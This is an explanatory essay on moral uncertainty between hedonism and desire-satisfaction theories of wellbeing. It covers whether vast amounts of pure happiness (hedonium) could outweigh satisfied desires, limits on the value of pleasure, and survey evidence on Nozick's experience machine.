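# Moral uncertainty and whether pure happiness can outweigh the satisfaction of desires

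## What do the hedonic and preference-based accounts say, and what is moral uncertainty?

In philosophy, a being's wellbeing is what is good for that being. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it consists in. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a being and only pain is bad in itself. On the preference-based account, also called the desire theory, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. The difference can matter little in practice, because people mostly want what they enjoy and enjoy getting what they want. It matters more when we ask whether a large enough amount of happiness that nobody wanted could be worth more than the satisfaction of desires that people do have. Anyone who finds both accounts plausible also faces moral uncertainty, because they have to choose while unsure which account is right.

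### Wellbeing

The definition depends mainly on the words "good for." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the recipients, but it is an open question whether it is good for the giver. Wellbeing can also be negative, as it is for someone in terrible, unending agony.

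A theory of wellbeing deals only with what is good in itself, not with what is good because of something else it brings. *Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) gives the example of medicine, which is good because it brings health. Health may in turn be good because of something else.

Neither hedonism nor the preference-based account implies, by itself, anything about what people should do. Utilitarianism combines an account of wellbeing with the claim that the only moral requirement is to produce the largest total wellbeing, summed over everyone affected. One can accept hedonism and reject utilitarianism, for instance by holding that people have rights that no total can override. One can also think, as Heathwood allows, that a benefit to someone who doesn't deserve it makes his life better without making the world better. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a short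 guide from a research organisation that looks for effective ways to raise wellbeing, also separates what wellbeing is from whether anyone ought to maximise it. So an objection to adding up different people's wellbeing is not in itself an objection to hedonism or the preference-based account.

### Hedonism

Pleasures of every kind count, including those of falling in love, finishing a proof, reading a novel and eating chocolate. Hedonism in this sense is neither the claim that people only ever pursue their own pleasure nor advice to chase pleasure. Hedonists have long recognised that some people enjoy life most when they aim at something else.

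Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so a faint pleasure that lasts long enough can be worth more than a brief and intense one. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Critics have long doubted that Mill's view is hedonism. If pleasantness is what makes a pleasure good, and intensity and duration already fix how pleasant it is, it's hard to see what quality could add. The dispute matters for arguments about very large amounts of happiness, which work easily on Bentham's version but may not work at all on Mill's.

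Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. It might be a single sensation, something like a taste, that many different activities cause. The usual objection comes from introspection. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, compares the pleasures of drinking when very thirsty, listening to music, solving a hard problem, watching a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no distinctive quality that they share. Heathwood also objects to the sensation view by describing a creature that isn't attracted to the supposed sensation of pleasure or bothered by the sensation of pain. It seems odd to say that this creature is enjoying itself or suffering, yet the sensation view appears to allow it.

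On the rival view, pleasure is a matter of attitude, and an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes or enjoys it for how it otherwise feels. Parfit says that all pleasures are wanted while they last, and that the more someone wants an experience, the greater the pleasure. This deals with the case of the indifferent creature, but it brings hedonism close to preference-based accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the line between the two becomes hard to pin down if pleasure is just experience that the subject wants to continue. However, hedonists who hold the attitude view count only attitudes towards one's own present experience, whereas a preference-based account can count desires about anything, including things the person never experiences.

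The meaning of "happiness that nobody wanted" also depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a sensation, a being with no desires could have it. But if pleasure is an experience that the being wants while having it, happiness can be unwanted only in the sense that no one wanted it beforehand or that it satisfies none of the being's other desires.

### The preference-based account

In the simplest form of the preference-based account, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what one wants is good in itself and not getting it is bad, and more so the stronger the desire. Economists did much to spread this account. Early welfare economists such as A.C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, which they measured indirectly through desires, as shown by what people will pay. Their successors dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare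 to be the satisfaction of preferences.

The word "satisfaction" is misleading here, because a desire counts as satisfied when the thing wanted happens, even if the person feels no satisfaction and never finds out. In Parfit's example, someone meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but the two never meet again and the well-wisher never hears of it. If every desire counts, the recovery has made the well-wisher's own life go better.

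Parfit finds this implausible and considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life. That version still doesn't require people to know whether their desires are satisfied. If a parent in exile wanted above all to be a good parent, and her mistakes ruin her children's lives, her own life is worse for it even though she never hears the news. Some desire theorists want to add an awareness requirement, which the standard form of the account lacks. Heathwood points out that the well-wisher more plausibly benefits if he learns of the recovery, but that the requirement also has a drawback, since a spouse's affair could then do no harm to someone who never discovers it and whose experience it never affects. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, counts whether to require awareness among the most important questions desire theorists have to settle.

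Versions of the preference-based account differ over which desires count, but nearly all leave out desires for things wanted only as a means to something else. A skier who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her trip gains nothing from the snow if she has to cancel.

Desires that rest on a mistake are a harder case. Suppose someone longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The common remedy is to count only his *informed* desires, meaning those he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. But a fully informed version of him may want quite different things from the person he is now. James Griffin, who had no taste for caviar, observed that even if he would want it after a proper education of the palate, giving him some now would be no favour. Heathwood doubts that the remedy is needed.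 He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it but bad for him overall, because the illness frustrates so many of his other desires.

Preference-based theories differ on whether to add up single desires or look at preferences about a whole life. Parfit calls the first kind summative and objects to it with an example. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterward, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. The drug itself causes neither pleasure nor pain, but going without it hurts. Each morning adds a strong, satisfied desire, and in time the sum outweighs your wish not to be an addict, however strong that wish is. Summative theories therefore imply that the injection has improved your life, which few people will believe. Parfit prefers *global* versions, which count only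 preferences about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. On these versions, the injection makes your life worse because you wish not to be an addict. The Happier Lives Institute notes that global versions have trouble accounting for dogs, which seem to have wellbeing but have no views on how their lives are going overall.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, instead distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to pursue it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The addict's morning craving seems merely behavioural, so a theory that counts only genuine attraction could exclude it without requiring anyone to have preferences about a whole life.

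Objective list theories reject both accounts because they hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. The list may also include pleasure.

### Agreement and disagreement

A thirsty walker wants a drink of water, gets one and enjoys it. On both accounts this is good for her, for the hedonist because of how the drink felt and for the desire theorist because she got what she wanted. The two accounts can also agree about whole lives. The Happier Lives Institute observes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high wellbeing on any plausible theory.

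Now take a monk who has chosen to fast for a day. He wants to complete the fast more than he wants anything else that day. The hunger is unpleasant, he dislikes it while it lasts, and the fast brings him no joy that makes up for it. A meal would have given him a more pleasant day. On hedonism the meal is better for him, and on the preference-based account the fast is. (The stipulation about joy is needed, because many people who fast find peace in it, and enough peace would bring the accounts back into agreement.)

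Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers, preferring to think in torment rather than be confused and euphoric. Parfit grants that euphoria is the more pleasant state. He thinks a defender of preferences should claim only that Freud's life went better because it went as Freud preferred. The best-known imaginary case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, though none of the events would actually happen.

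### Moral uncertainty

Suppose the monastery's cook has to decide what to leave at the monk's door. He knows that the monk will eat whatever is there, how pleasant the meal would be, and how much the monk wants to keep the fast. He cares only about what is best for the monk. He may still not know what to do, because he doesn't know whether the monk's pleasure or his preference determines what is best for him.

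Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, and it would remain even if we knew all the empirical facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

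MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty ought to be common, because ethics is difficult and thoughtful, well-read people disagree about it. People are also generally overconfident. In psychological research they cite, subsets of claims that subjects were 98% certain of turned out to be wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs the same way, but it would be surprising if people weren't overconfident about ethics too.

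A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The cook might have a credence of 0.6 in hedonism and 0.4 in the preference-based account, though the numbers needn't be that exact. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given moral theory. An account of wellbeing is not a complete moral theory, but MacAskill and colleagues also allow credences in partial theories and single moral considerations. The cook cares only about the monk's good, so on each account, an option is as choiceworthy for the cook as it is good for the monk.

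An example from MacAskill and colleagues counts against the view that the cook should simply act on the account he finds more likely. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so ordering the foie gras seems a mistake even given what she mostly believes. The cook's choice is harder because whatever he picks is worse on one of the accounts, and philosophers disagree about which rule he should follow.

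### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Any rule for weighing the accounts against each other depends on how much information each one gives. Suppose the cook can leave a full meal, bread and water, or nothing, and that according to hedonism the monk's day would then be worth 8, 4 or 2 hedons, where a hedon is a stipulated unit of pleasure. The other columns show those numbers rewritten.

| What the cook leaves | Hedons | Squared | Doubled, plus 10 | Doubled |
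|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full meal | 8 | 64 | 26 | 16 |
| Bread and water | 4 | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 14 | 4 |

If choiceworthiness is *ordinal*, the numbers represent only the order of the options, and they can be changed in any way that preserves that order. All four columns have the same order, so they describe the same theory, and there is no fact about how much better the full meal is than bread and water.

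On an *interval scale*, the ratios between gaps are meaningful. In hedons, the step from bread and water to the full meal (4) is twice the step from nothing to bread and water (2). Doubling all the numbers and adding 10 gives steps of 8 and 4, so the ratio is still two to one. Squaring the original numbers gives steps of 48 and 12, a ratio of four to one, so squaring is no longer allowed. We can only multiply all the numbers by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales.

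A *ratio scale*, like the one we use for length, also has a real zero, so it makes sense to call one option twice as good as another. The full meal is worth twice as much as bread and water in hedons (8 against 4) and still is after doubling (16 against 8), but not if we then add 10 (26 against 18). The only change a ratio scale allows is multiplying every value by the same positive number.

Hedonism may well have a real zero, at the point where pleasure and pain balance. A summative preference account may have one too, since Parfit gives satisfied desires positive numbers and frustrated ones negative numbers, and notes that the choice of unit doesn't affect the result. Global preferences might provide much less information, because someone can prefer one whole life to another without there being any fact about how much. Some theories even leave certain options unranked against each other.

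The comparisons so far are all within one theory. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories *unit-comparable* when it also makes sense to say how many times as large a gap on one is as a gap on the other. Suppose that on the preference-based account the monk's day is worth 5 preference units if he fasts and 1 if he eats the full meal. The fast is then ahead by 4 preference units but behind by 6 hedons on hedonism. Although 6 is more than 4, the cook can't conclude that the meal wins, because doubling every preference number would put the fast ahead by 8 without changing anything about the monk or what the preference-based account implies for him.

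## What is claimed when pure happiness is said to outweigh satisfied desires?

The cook has to feed one monk and is considering two accounts of what is good for him. Other people who wonder whether happiness can outweigh satisfied desires may have a different problem. They may have to choose between people, or they may be sure that pleasure and satisfied desire both count but unsure how much each counts. Saying that pure happiness outweighs satisfied desires can mean at least four different things, and an argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

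### Four readings

The claim may be about a single life. The monk would gain pleasure from the meal but lose the fast he wants, and someone might hold that a pleasant enough meal would leave him better off. It may also be about one person's pleasure and another's desires. Suppose the monks want to keep their valley quiet, but a spa there would give its guests a great deal of pleasure. Someone who thinks pleasure can make up for a frustrated desire within one life might still deny that the guests' pleasure makes up for the monks' loss.

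Trades within one life and trades between people can each involve weighing inside one theory or across theories. A theory of wellbeing might count pleasure and satisfied desire as two separate goods. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) calls a theory with more than one such good pluralist. A pluralist weighs pleasure against satisfied desire inside one theory. The cook thinks only one of the two is good in itself for the monk and doesn't know which, so he has to weigh across theories, comparing the meal's value if hedonism is true with the fast's value if the preference-based account is true.

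Whether pure happiness can outweigh satisfied desires is open to argument only for people who give some weight to both, either because they are pluralists or because they are unsure which account is right. Someone certain of hedonism must prefer the faintest pleasure to any number of satisfied desires that bring no pleasure, while someone certain of the desire theory must prefer one satisfied desire to any amount of happiness that satisfies none.

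### The argument

The general argument has four premises:

1. Pleasure is good for a being whether or not anyone wanted it.
2. The value of pleasure adds up without limit.
3. No satisfied desire is beyond price in pleasure.
4. Happiness in new beings counts as much as benefits to existing ones.

It follows that for any given set of satisfied desires, some amount of pure happiness is worth more.

To see how the middle two premises lead to this conclusion, let *v(h)* be the value of *h* hedons and *D* the value of the satisfied desires on the same scale. If no desire has infinite value, *D* is finite. If the value of pleasure has no limit, *v(h)* exceeds any finite number when *h* is large enough, including *D*.

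The value of happiness doesn't have to grow in proportion to the pleasure for it to outweigh satisfied desires. Suppose the desires are worth 20. If each hedon adds 1, then 21 hedons are enough. If value grows as the natural logarithm of 1 + *h*, about 485 million hedons are enough. But if *v(h)* is 10*h*/(*h* + 1), the total never reaches 10, so no amount of happiness is enough. Diminishing returns without a ceiling only increase the number of hedons needed, so an opponent who wants to block the conclusion by denying premise 2 has to argue that the value of happiness has a ceiling.

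The readings need different premises:

| Reading | Unwanted pleasure is good | Its value has no limit | No desire is beyond price | New beings count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one life | Yes | Yes, within that life | Yes | No |
| Between people | Yes | Yes, in total | Yes | Only if some of the happy beings are new |
| Inside a pluralist theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if some of the happy beings are new |
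| Across theories | Some credence is enough | On hedonism, yes | An exchange rate takes its place | Some credence is enough, if there are new beings |

Someone who weighs across theories doesn't have to believe any of the premises outright. They need some credence in a version of hedonism on which pleasure adds up in this way. They also need an exchange rate between hedons and preference units, if one exists. Trades between people need the further assumption that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The controversial premise about new beings matters mostly for scale, because existing people can hold only so much happiness and new beings could far outnumber them.

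### Hedonium

The largest amounts of pure happiness discussed in the literature appear in Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), an essay addressed to utilitarians who add up pleasure and subtract pain. Shulman notes that the Sun puts out many times more energy than all life on Earth uses, and that nervous systems use only part of life's share. Efficient computers could emulate animal nervous systems with much less energy, and one could then strip the software down to whatever features yield the most pleasure. Shulman calls computing hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium" and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to either, all the human and animal life on Earth would be negligible in the hedonistic total.

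According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also defines hedonium, as an arrangement of the universe's resources that is optimal for producing pleasurable experience. The entry gives a broader term, "utilitronium", which can mean matter optimised for whatever has ultimate value. On a preference-based account, that would be satisfied preferences, so hedonism isn't the only view that allows very large totals of value.

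Shulman warns against judging hedonium by human pleasures. In people, the pain of a deadly injury may be stronger than the pleasure of orgasm, but evolution explains this, because death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one sexual act increases it. Hedonium wouldn't have to copy that pattern, and by default he expects pleasure and pain to take equal resources to produce. His argument is about how much pleasure there could be, and someone who accepts it can still believe that the value of pleasure has a limit.

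### Can happiness be free of desire?

Hedonium could be happy without wanting anything if pleasure is a sensation. But if pleasure is a matter of attitude, happiness and satisfied desires may be the same thing. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) argues that the best form of hedonism and the best form of the desire theory are the same theory.

Heathwood begins by repairing the desire theory. Suppose someone has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before it he comes to prefer easy listening. Playing rock and roll would do him no good, so a desire should count only while he has it. The well-wisher who never hears of the stranger's recovery gains nothing either, so Heathwood also requires the person to believe that the desire is satisfied. On the resulting theory, people are well off to the extent that they believe they are getting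 what they currently want for its own sake. Each desire adds its intensity to their welfare if they believe it is satisfied, and subtracts it if they believe it is frustrated.

Heathwood then revises hedonism, because a person who wants peace and quiet more than pleasant sensations, and gets it, seems well off. He takes pleasure to be the attitude of being pleased that something is the case, and again adds up the intensities. His analysis of that attitude connects the two theories. To be pleased at a given time that something is so, for its own sake, is to want it for its own sake and believe that it is so, both at that time. If this is right, "pleasure" and "believed satisfaction of a present desire" refer to the same thing. Heathwood treats desire as more basic because nobody can be pleased about something without believing it, and he thinks two separate attitudes couldn't be necessarily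 connected in this way. He concludes that pleasure must be a compound with belief as one of its parts.

The obvious counterexamples are pleasures nobody wanted and desires that bring no pleasure when satisfied. Heathwood's wife once began massaging his shoulders while he was working. He hadn't been thinking about a massage, but he enjoyed it, and he says he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them. Another time he wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them at the first bite. By then, he says, he no longer wanted to be tasting them. He argues that in both cases the desire and the pleasure come and go together.

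On this view happiness can't be wholly unwanted. If the monk wants the fast for its own sake and believes he is keeping it, he is pleased about it in Heathwood's sense, however little joy he feels, so a hedonist has to weigh that pleasure against his hunger. Heathwood allows, though, that the real dispute may be over whether anything beyond a person's mental states affects how well off she is. A desire theorist who counts the undiscovered affair as a harm will reject this convergence of the two theories, unless both also require that what pleases people be true.

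A hedonist can reply by rejecting the analysis of pleasure. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, discusses Shelly Kagan's suggestion that pleasantness is like volume. A bell and a car horn sound very different, but both have a volume, and different experiences could likewise each have a degree of pleasantness. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends a view of this kind, on which pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension of experience. On such a view, a being could have pleasant experiences and no desires about them. Crisp objects that listeners can identify loudness by introspection, so the comparison doesn't answer Parfit's point about pleasures. Antonin Broi raises a further difficulty, arguing that the value of pleasure may depend on the subject's attitudes even if attitudinal theories are false, provided that the feel of pleasure reduces to some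 physical or functional property.

Alternatively, the hedonist can accept that pleasure involves desire but count only desires about one's own present experience, as Crisp does in his draft. This reply is safer because it doesn't depend on finding an elusive feeling common to all pleasures.

 

It also leaves the general argument nearly intact, because premise 1 can still be true of pleasure that nobody wanted beforehand. Hedonium would then have to want its own present experience, and it would get what it wants at every instant. A desire theorist who counts every desire would have to count these. To call hedonium worthless, she would need to exclude such desires or deny that it is good to create desires in order to satisfy them.

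### Does the value of pleasure have a limit?

Crisp's best-known example tests whether faint pleasures can add up to more than a rich human life. A soul waiting to be born must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77, and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 1, the oyster's total overtakes his after 77,000 years, but most people would still choose Haydn's life.

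Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures offers a way to agree with them. For Mill, one pleasure is higher in quality than another if competent judges, who know and can appreciate both, "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". Crisp imagines a woman who has drunk ice-cold lemonade on a hot day and has also read *Pride and Prejudice*. She may say that no amount of lemonade would give her what she enjoyed in the novel, such as its wit and characterization. Crisp thinks a hedonist can accept her ranking, because enjoyment is still the only thing that makes either experience good for her.

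This limit is awkward because pleasures can be arranged in a long series from the novel down to the lemonade, each only slightly less good than the one before. If enough of each pleasure could make up for any amount of the one before it, then enough lemonade could make up for the novel. So if no amount of lemonade is enough, there must be two adjacent pleasures in the series that hardly differ, where no amount of the worse one can make up for some amount of the better one. Pummer uses the term "hypersensitivity" for cases where an arbitrarily large difference in value depends on a very slight difference in the facts. He notes that hedonists who rank some pleasures above any amount of others face a version of this problem.

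Brännmark (2007), in *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*, instead reads Mill as saying that competent judges' preferences make some pleasures better, rather than just detecting which ones are. The value of a pleasure is its quantity modified by that quality. On this reading, a fool could be perfectly satisfied and have no happiness at all, if his pleasures would mean nothing to a competent judge. This would severely limit the value of some pleasures, but it makes a pleasure's value depend on what somebody prefers, so someone who thinks pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it can't accept it.

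Crisp considers a second offer, in which the angel changes the soul's desires so that it intensely wants the oyster's pleasures, both now and throughout its life. He thinks the hedonist must then accept that the oyster's life is better. But he holds that stronger desire increases enjoyment, so this oyster is no longer only mildly pleased. The case is therefore little evidence about whether faint pleasures add up without limit.

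Pluralists have their own reasons for a ceiling on how good some lives can be. Pummer considers the constraint that a life with no pleasure and enough pain can't be better than some fixed level, however much knowledge, friendship and satisfied desire it contains. He also states a similar constraint for desires, that a life with no satisfied desires and enough frustration can't rise above some fixed level, whatever other goods it contains. Those goods include pleasure, so this second constraint contradicts the claim that enough pleasure can always make up for frustration within one life.

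Pummer's objections to the constraint on pain also apply here. Suppose two lives contain no satisfied desires, one has exactly the critical amount of frustration and the other slightly less, and we add the same enormous amount of pleasure to both. If there is no limit to what pleasure can contribute below the critical amount, the second life becomes arbitrarily better than the first, which is the same hypersensitivity as before. The pluralist can avoid this by limiting what pleasure contributes to *any* life, but then very large differences in pleasure barely matter. In Pummer's illustration, where the limited goods are the ones other than pleasure, raising them from 5 units to 200 adds 699 points of wellbeing, while raising them from 500 to 20 million adds less than a hundredth of a point. He finds this implausible, but someone who already believes in steeply diminishing returns may not,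 so this objection is weaker than the one from hypersensitivity.

### Identical copies of one good life

Another kind of limit concerns repetition. William MacAskill's draft paper *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) compares two worlds with the same enormous population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two common principles together imply the opposite. By the Pareto principle, a world is better if some people are better off and none are worse off, so raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would improve it. The improved world would have the same number of people at the same level as Homogeneity. By the principle of Anonymity, only the number of people at each level matters, so these two worlds are equally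 good. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety.

With digital minds, a civilisation could face this choice in practice, because it could find the design that yields the most wellbeing from given resources and run it over and over. On most theories of the value of populations, it should do so. MacAskill instead proposes placing all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it, and the brighter a spot already is, the less further experiences add. In a toy version with nine cells, a cell that receives *x* units of positive wellbeing has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and the brightness never reaches 1. Copies of a single life can reach at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

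If this is right, the value of pleasure has a limit. The map can also include satisfied preferences, and if a varied set of them had a value of 7 in the toy version, no number of copies of one pleasure could match it. Very different pleasures would be worth more than copies, so the view counts against uniform hedonium more than against pure happiness in general. It also has little effect on ordinary amounts of wellbeing. MacAskill prefers versions in which value grows almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies.

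MacAskill's supporting arguments appeal to other cases of repetition. He thinks most people wouldn't choose to relive one perfect experience forever, even if they would never get bored, and that creating Michelangelo's *David* for the first time seems worth more than making a replica later. A sceptic can answer that variety is useful for learning, or that people who are unsure what is valuable should hedge by producing many kinds of thing. MacAskill accepts both points but still finds Homogeneity worse.

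The main difficulty is suffering. If its badness also levels off, then in a universe with enough suffering, adding much more of the same kind can be better than doing nothing, as long as one barely good life comes with it. If its badness doesn't level off, a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh a nearly certain utopia. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) makes the more general criticism that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which no theorist can work out for them in advance. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found the best life to copy, but it doesn't show that the value of copies has a limit, because a total can be unknown without being limited.

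### Is any satisfied desire beyond price?

Someone can reject every limit on the value of pleasure and still resist the conclusion by holding that some desires are worth more than any amount of it. A mother might refuse to give up her daughter's safety for any amount of pleasure, yet she may accept a small risk of an accident to drive her daughter to the beach for an enjoyable afternoon. If safety were worth infinitely more than pleasure, even that risk would outweigh the afternoon, so a defender of this view would have to explain why small risks don't count. The mother's refusal might instead express a duty to her daughter rather than a claim about her own wellbeing.

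Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives another reason why sacrificing satisfied desires for pure happiness seems wrong. The monster gains far more wellbeing from whatever other people give up than they lose, and its gains never diminish. A theory that maximises total wellbeing therefore requires them to sacrifice everything to it. If the monster's wellbeing consists of pleasure, the theory implies that enough of that pleasure outweighs everyone else's satisfied desires, and many people take this as a reason to reject the theory.

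But Nozick's monster could just as well have enormously strong desires and get what it wants. Adding up satisfied desires would then favour it too, so the example gives no reason to count satisfied desires instead of pleasure. The example is about trades between people. Someone who believes in rights can agree that the monster would gain more than everyone else would lose and still deny that the others must give way. Nozick's example doesn't settle whether the monster's pleasures would be worth giving up some of one's own satisfied desires, since that choice would sacrifice nobody else.

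## Do cases where happiness and desire come apart favour one account?

To choose between hedonism and the preference-based account, we need cases where someone gets a lot of happiness but little of what she wants, or the reverse. The utility monster doesn't help with this choice. Clear cases are fairly rare in ordinary life. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) guesses that his own selfish preferences match what would feel best about 90% of the time. His exceptions include people who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. Philosophers have relied mostly on imaginary cases, which can separate happiness from desire more completely but are harder to judge.

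### The experience machine as an argument

In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you are floating in a tank. To close some loopholes, Nozick's later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, has you plug in for life and forget having done so. Friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought you should still refuse to plug in.

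As an argument against hedonism, this runs roughly as follows:

1. Even when they consider only their own good, most reasonable people would refuse to plug in.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why it matters in this way to so many people is that it is good for them in itself.
4. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good for anyone in itself.

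So hedonism is probably false. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) states the first two premises in nearly this form. The argument can't be a strict proof, because people can be wrong to value something for its own sake.

Roger Crisp suggests that hedonists can reply to premise 3 by treating our belief in the value of reality as useful rather than accurate. People who read novels or play games only for pleasure tend to get less of it, so caring about these activities for their own sake would make us happier even if hedonism were true. This explanation is reasonable but not enough by itself, because we can also explain why evolution would make us value pleasure. The hedonist needs some reason to trust our belief in the value of pleasure more than our belief in the value of reality.

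### What people choose in surveys

Most of the recent debate is about premises 1 and 2. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), presented Nozick's 1974 version to 79 people, and only 16% said they would plug in. But about a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Some mentioned their responsibilities to others, which have no bearing on what is best for them.

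People may also refuse out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to unplug. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, and when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, 50% did.

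The prison version is weak evidence, since a hedonist and Nozick could both recommend staying out of prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose reality in this version without mentioning the prison. The Monaco version is better evidence. If people refused Nozick's machine because they wanted contact with reality, we'd expect far more than half to choose a real life that was also very pleasant.

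However, De Brigard's participants had to imagine that the machine was their status quo, so status quo bias may have favoured the machine. Weijers tried to remove this bias with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He has to choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people to ignore Boris's family and society and choose what would be best for him, and 54.5% chose the machine.

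Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, but 53% would accept a pill that provides pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so taking it doesn't mean living among illusions. It is arguably a better test of pure happiness than the machine, because someone who has no objection to feeling good for no reason can still refuse the machine out of dislike for deception.

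Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that none of this rescues hedonism. Boris's life would be much more pleasant in the machine, so people who think reality is good in itself can still recommend the machine to him if they think the extra pleasure is worth more than living in reality. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's participants chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

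Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and recruited 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This time 73 of them chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

| Choice offered | Study | Share choosing the machine or pill |
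|---|---|---|
| Plug in (Nozick's 1974 version) | Weijers | 16% of 79 |
| Plug in (short version) | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Take an experience pill | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Stay plugged in or go to prison | De Brigard | 87% |
| Stay plugged in or be a millionaire in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine more pleasant | Weijers | 54.5% of 82 |
| Boris, with both lives equally pleasant | Rowland | 10% of 81 |

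The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy severely criticises Rowland for not letting participants answer that the two lives are equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. But the missing option probably didn't produce the result. When Rowland asked the 73 participants to explain their answers, only one indicated that the choice between the lives made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

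A more serious difficulty is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version. Someone who is almost certain of hedonism should still choose reality for him, just as Jane should order the risotto although she doubts that animal welfare matters. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem. So Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but no evidence that they give it much.

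Crisp's version of the case has the same feature. He compares a rich life of writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries with a life in the machine that feels exactly the same. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that we may prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it benefits other people and the simulated one doesn't. Rowland told participants to ignore effects on others, but people may not be able to follow such an instruction, since many of Weijers's participants ignored parts of Nozick's story.

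Philosophers don't seem to be much better at imagining the case as described. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed signs of misimagining the case, compared with 39% of the laypeople, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. The samples are also narrow. De Brigard and Weijers surveyed students at English-speaking universities, and De Brigard's samples were small.

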